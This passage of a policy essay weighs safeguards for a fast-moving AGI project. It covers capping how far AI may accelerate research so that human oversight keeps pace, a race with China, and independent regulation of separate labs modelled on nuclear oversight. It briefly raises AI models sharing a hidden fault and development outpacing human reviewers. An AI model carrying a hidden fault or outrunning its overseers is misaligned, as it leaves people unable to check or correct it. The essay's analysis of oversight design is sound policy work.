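Hastings-Woodhouse would instead limit how much AI may speed up the research. She notes that if AI made development 30 times faster, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours on oversight to keep up. A hard limit would keep the pace slow enough for human reviewers. It would also keep more people in the project, which would preserve some of their power to object.

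The limit could quickly erase the American project's lead if China had no equivalent. If the American project kept to five times the normal pace and China reached ten times, China would gain five months of ordinary progress on it every month. At that rate, China would close a gap of eight months of ordinary progress in less than seven weeks. The American leaders would have to keep the limit when they were most tempted to drop it, and by then they might need very few people's cooperation to do so.

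### Whether separate companies could follow the same rules

Almost none of these safeguards requires a merger. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes binding rules for the country's 54 nuclear power plants without owning them. A similar board could require a safety case from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google before each large training run. Amodei's proposal to let public agencies or licensed outsiders block a company's training would give such a board most of the power it needs, and OpenAI's proposed thresholds could determine when the board acts.

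The United States learned from nuclear power that it helps to separate the builder from the regulator. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave regulation to a new agency. A merged AGI project would put building and regulating back under one government. Its board would be judging a programme on which the president had staked the country's security, whereas a regulator of private companies could refuse a company's plans without contradicting the president.

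Having separate companies also strengthens some of the safeguards. A company can take the government to court, and an employee who resigns in protest can find similar work elsewhere. Experts from one lab could review another's safety cases if the board protected trade secrets. Even if AI replaced most of the staff, the companies would still have different leaders and different models, and the models would be less likely to share a hidden fault.

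However, a regulator would have to watch more sites and deal with companies that wanted to hide their progress. The order in which it approved training runs could also create a new race. When American companies are only weeks apart, a lab that waited a month longer than its rival for permission might lose first place. The regulator could avoid this by setting a single capability limit and raising it for every company on the same day. A national project wouldn't need this arrangement, and its director could stop all its training at once, which might be decisive during an intelligence explosion.

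Both systems would need a government willing to use them. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Super Intelligence Force lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress. The force's report in February might recommend one. If the president wants speed, a licensing board for companies could be as weak as a board inside a merged project. But the heads of separate companies could still slow down voluntarily, as Anthropic did in November, unless the government used the Defense Production Act or another power to stop them.
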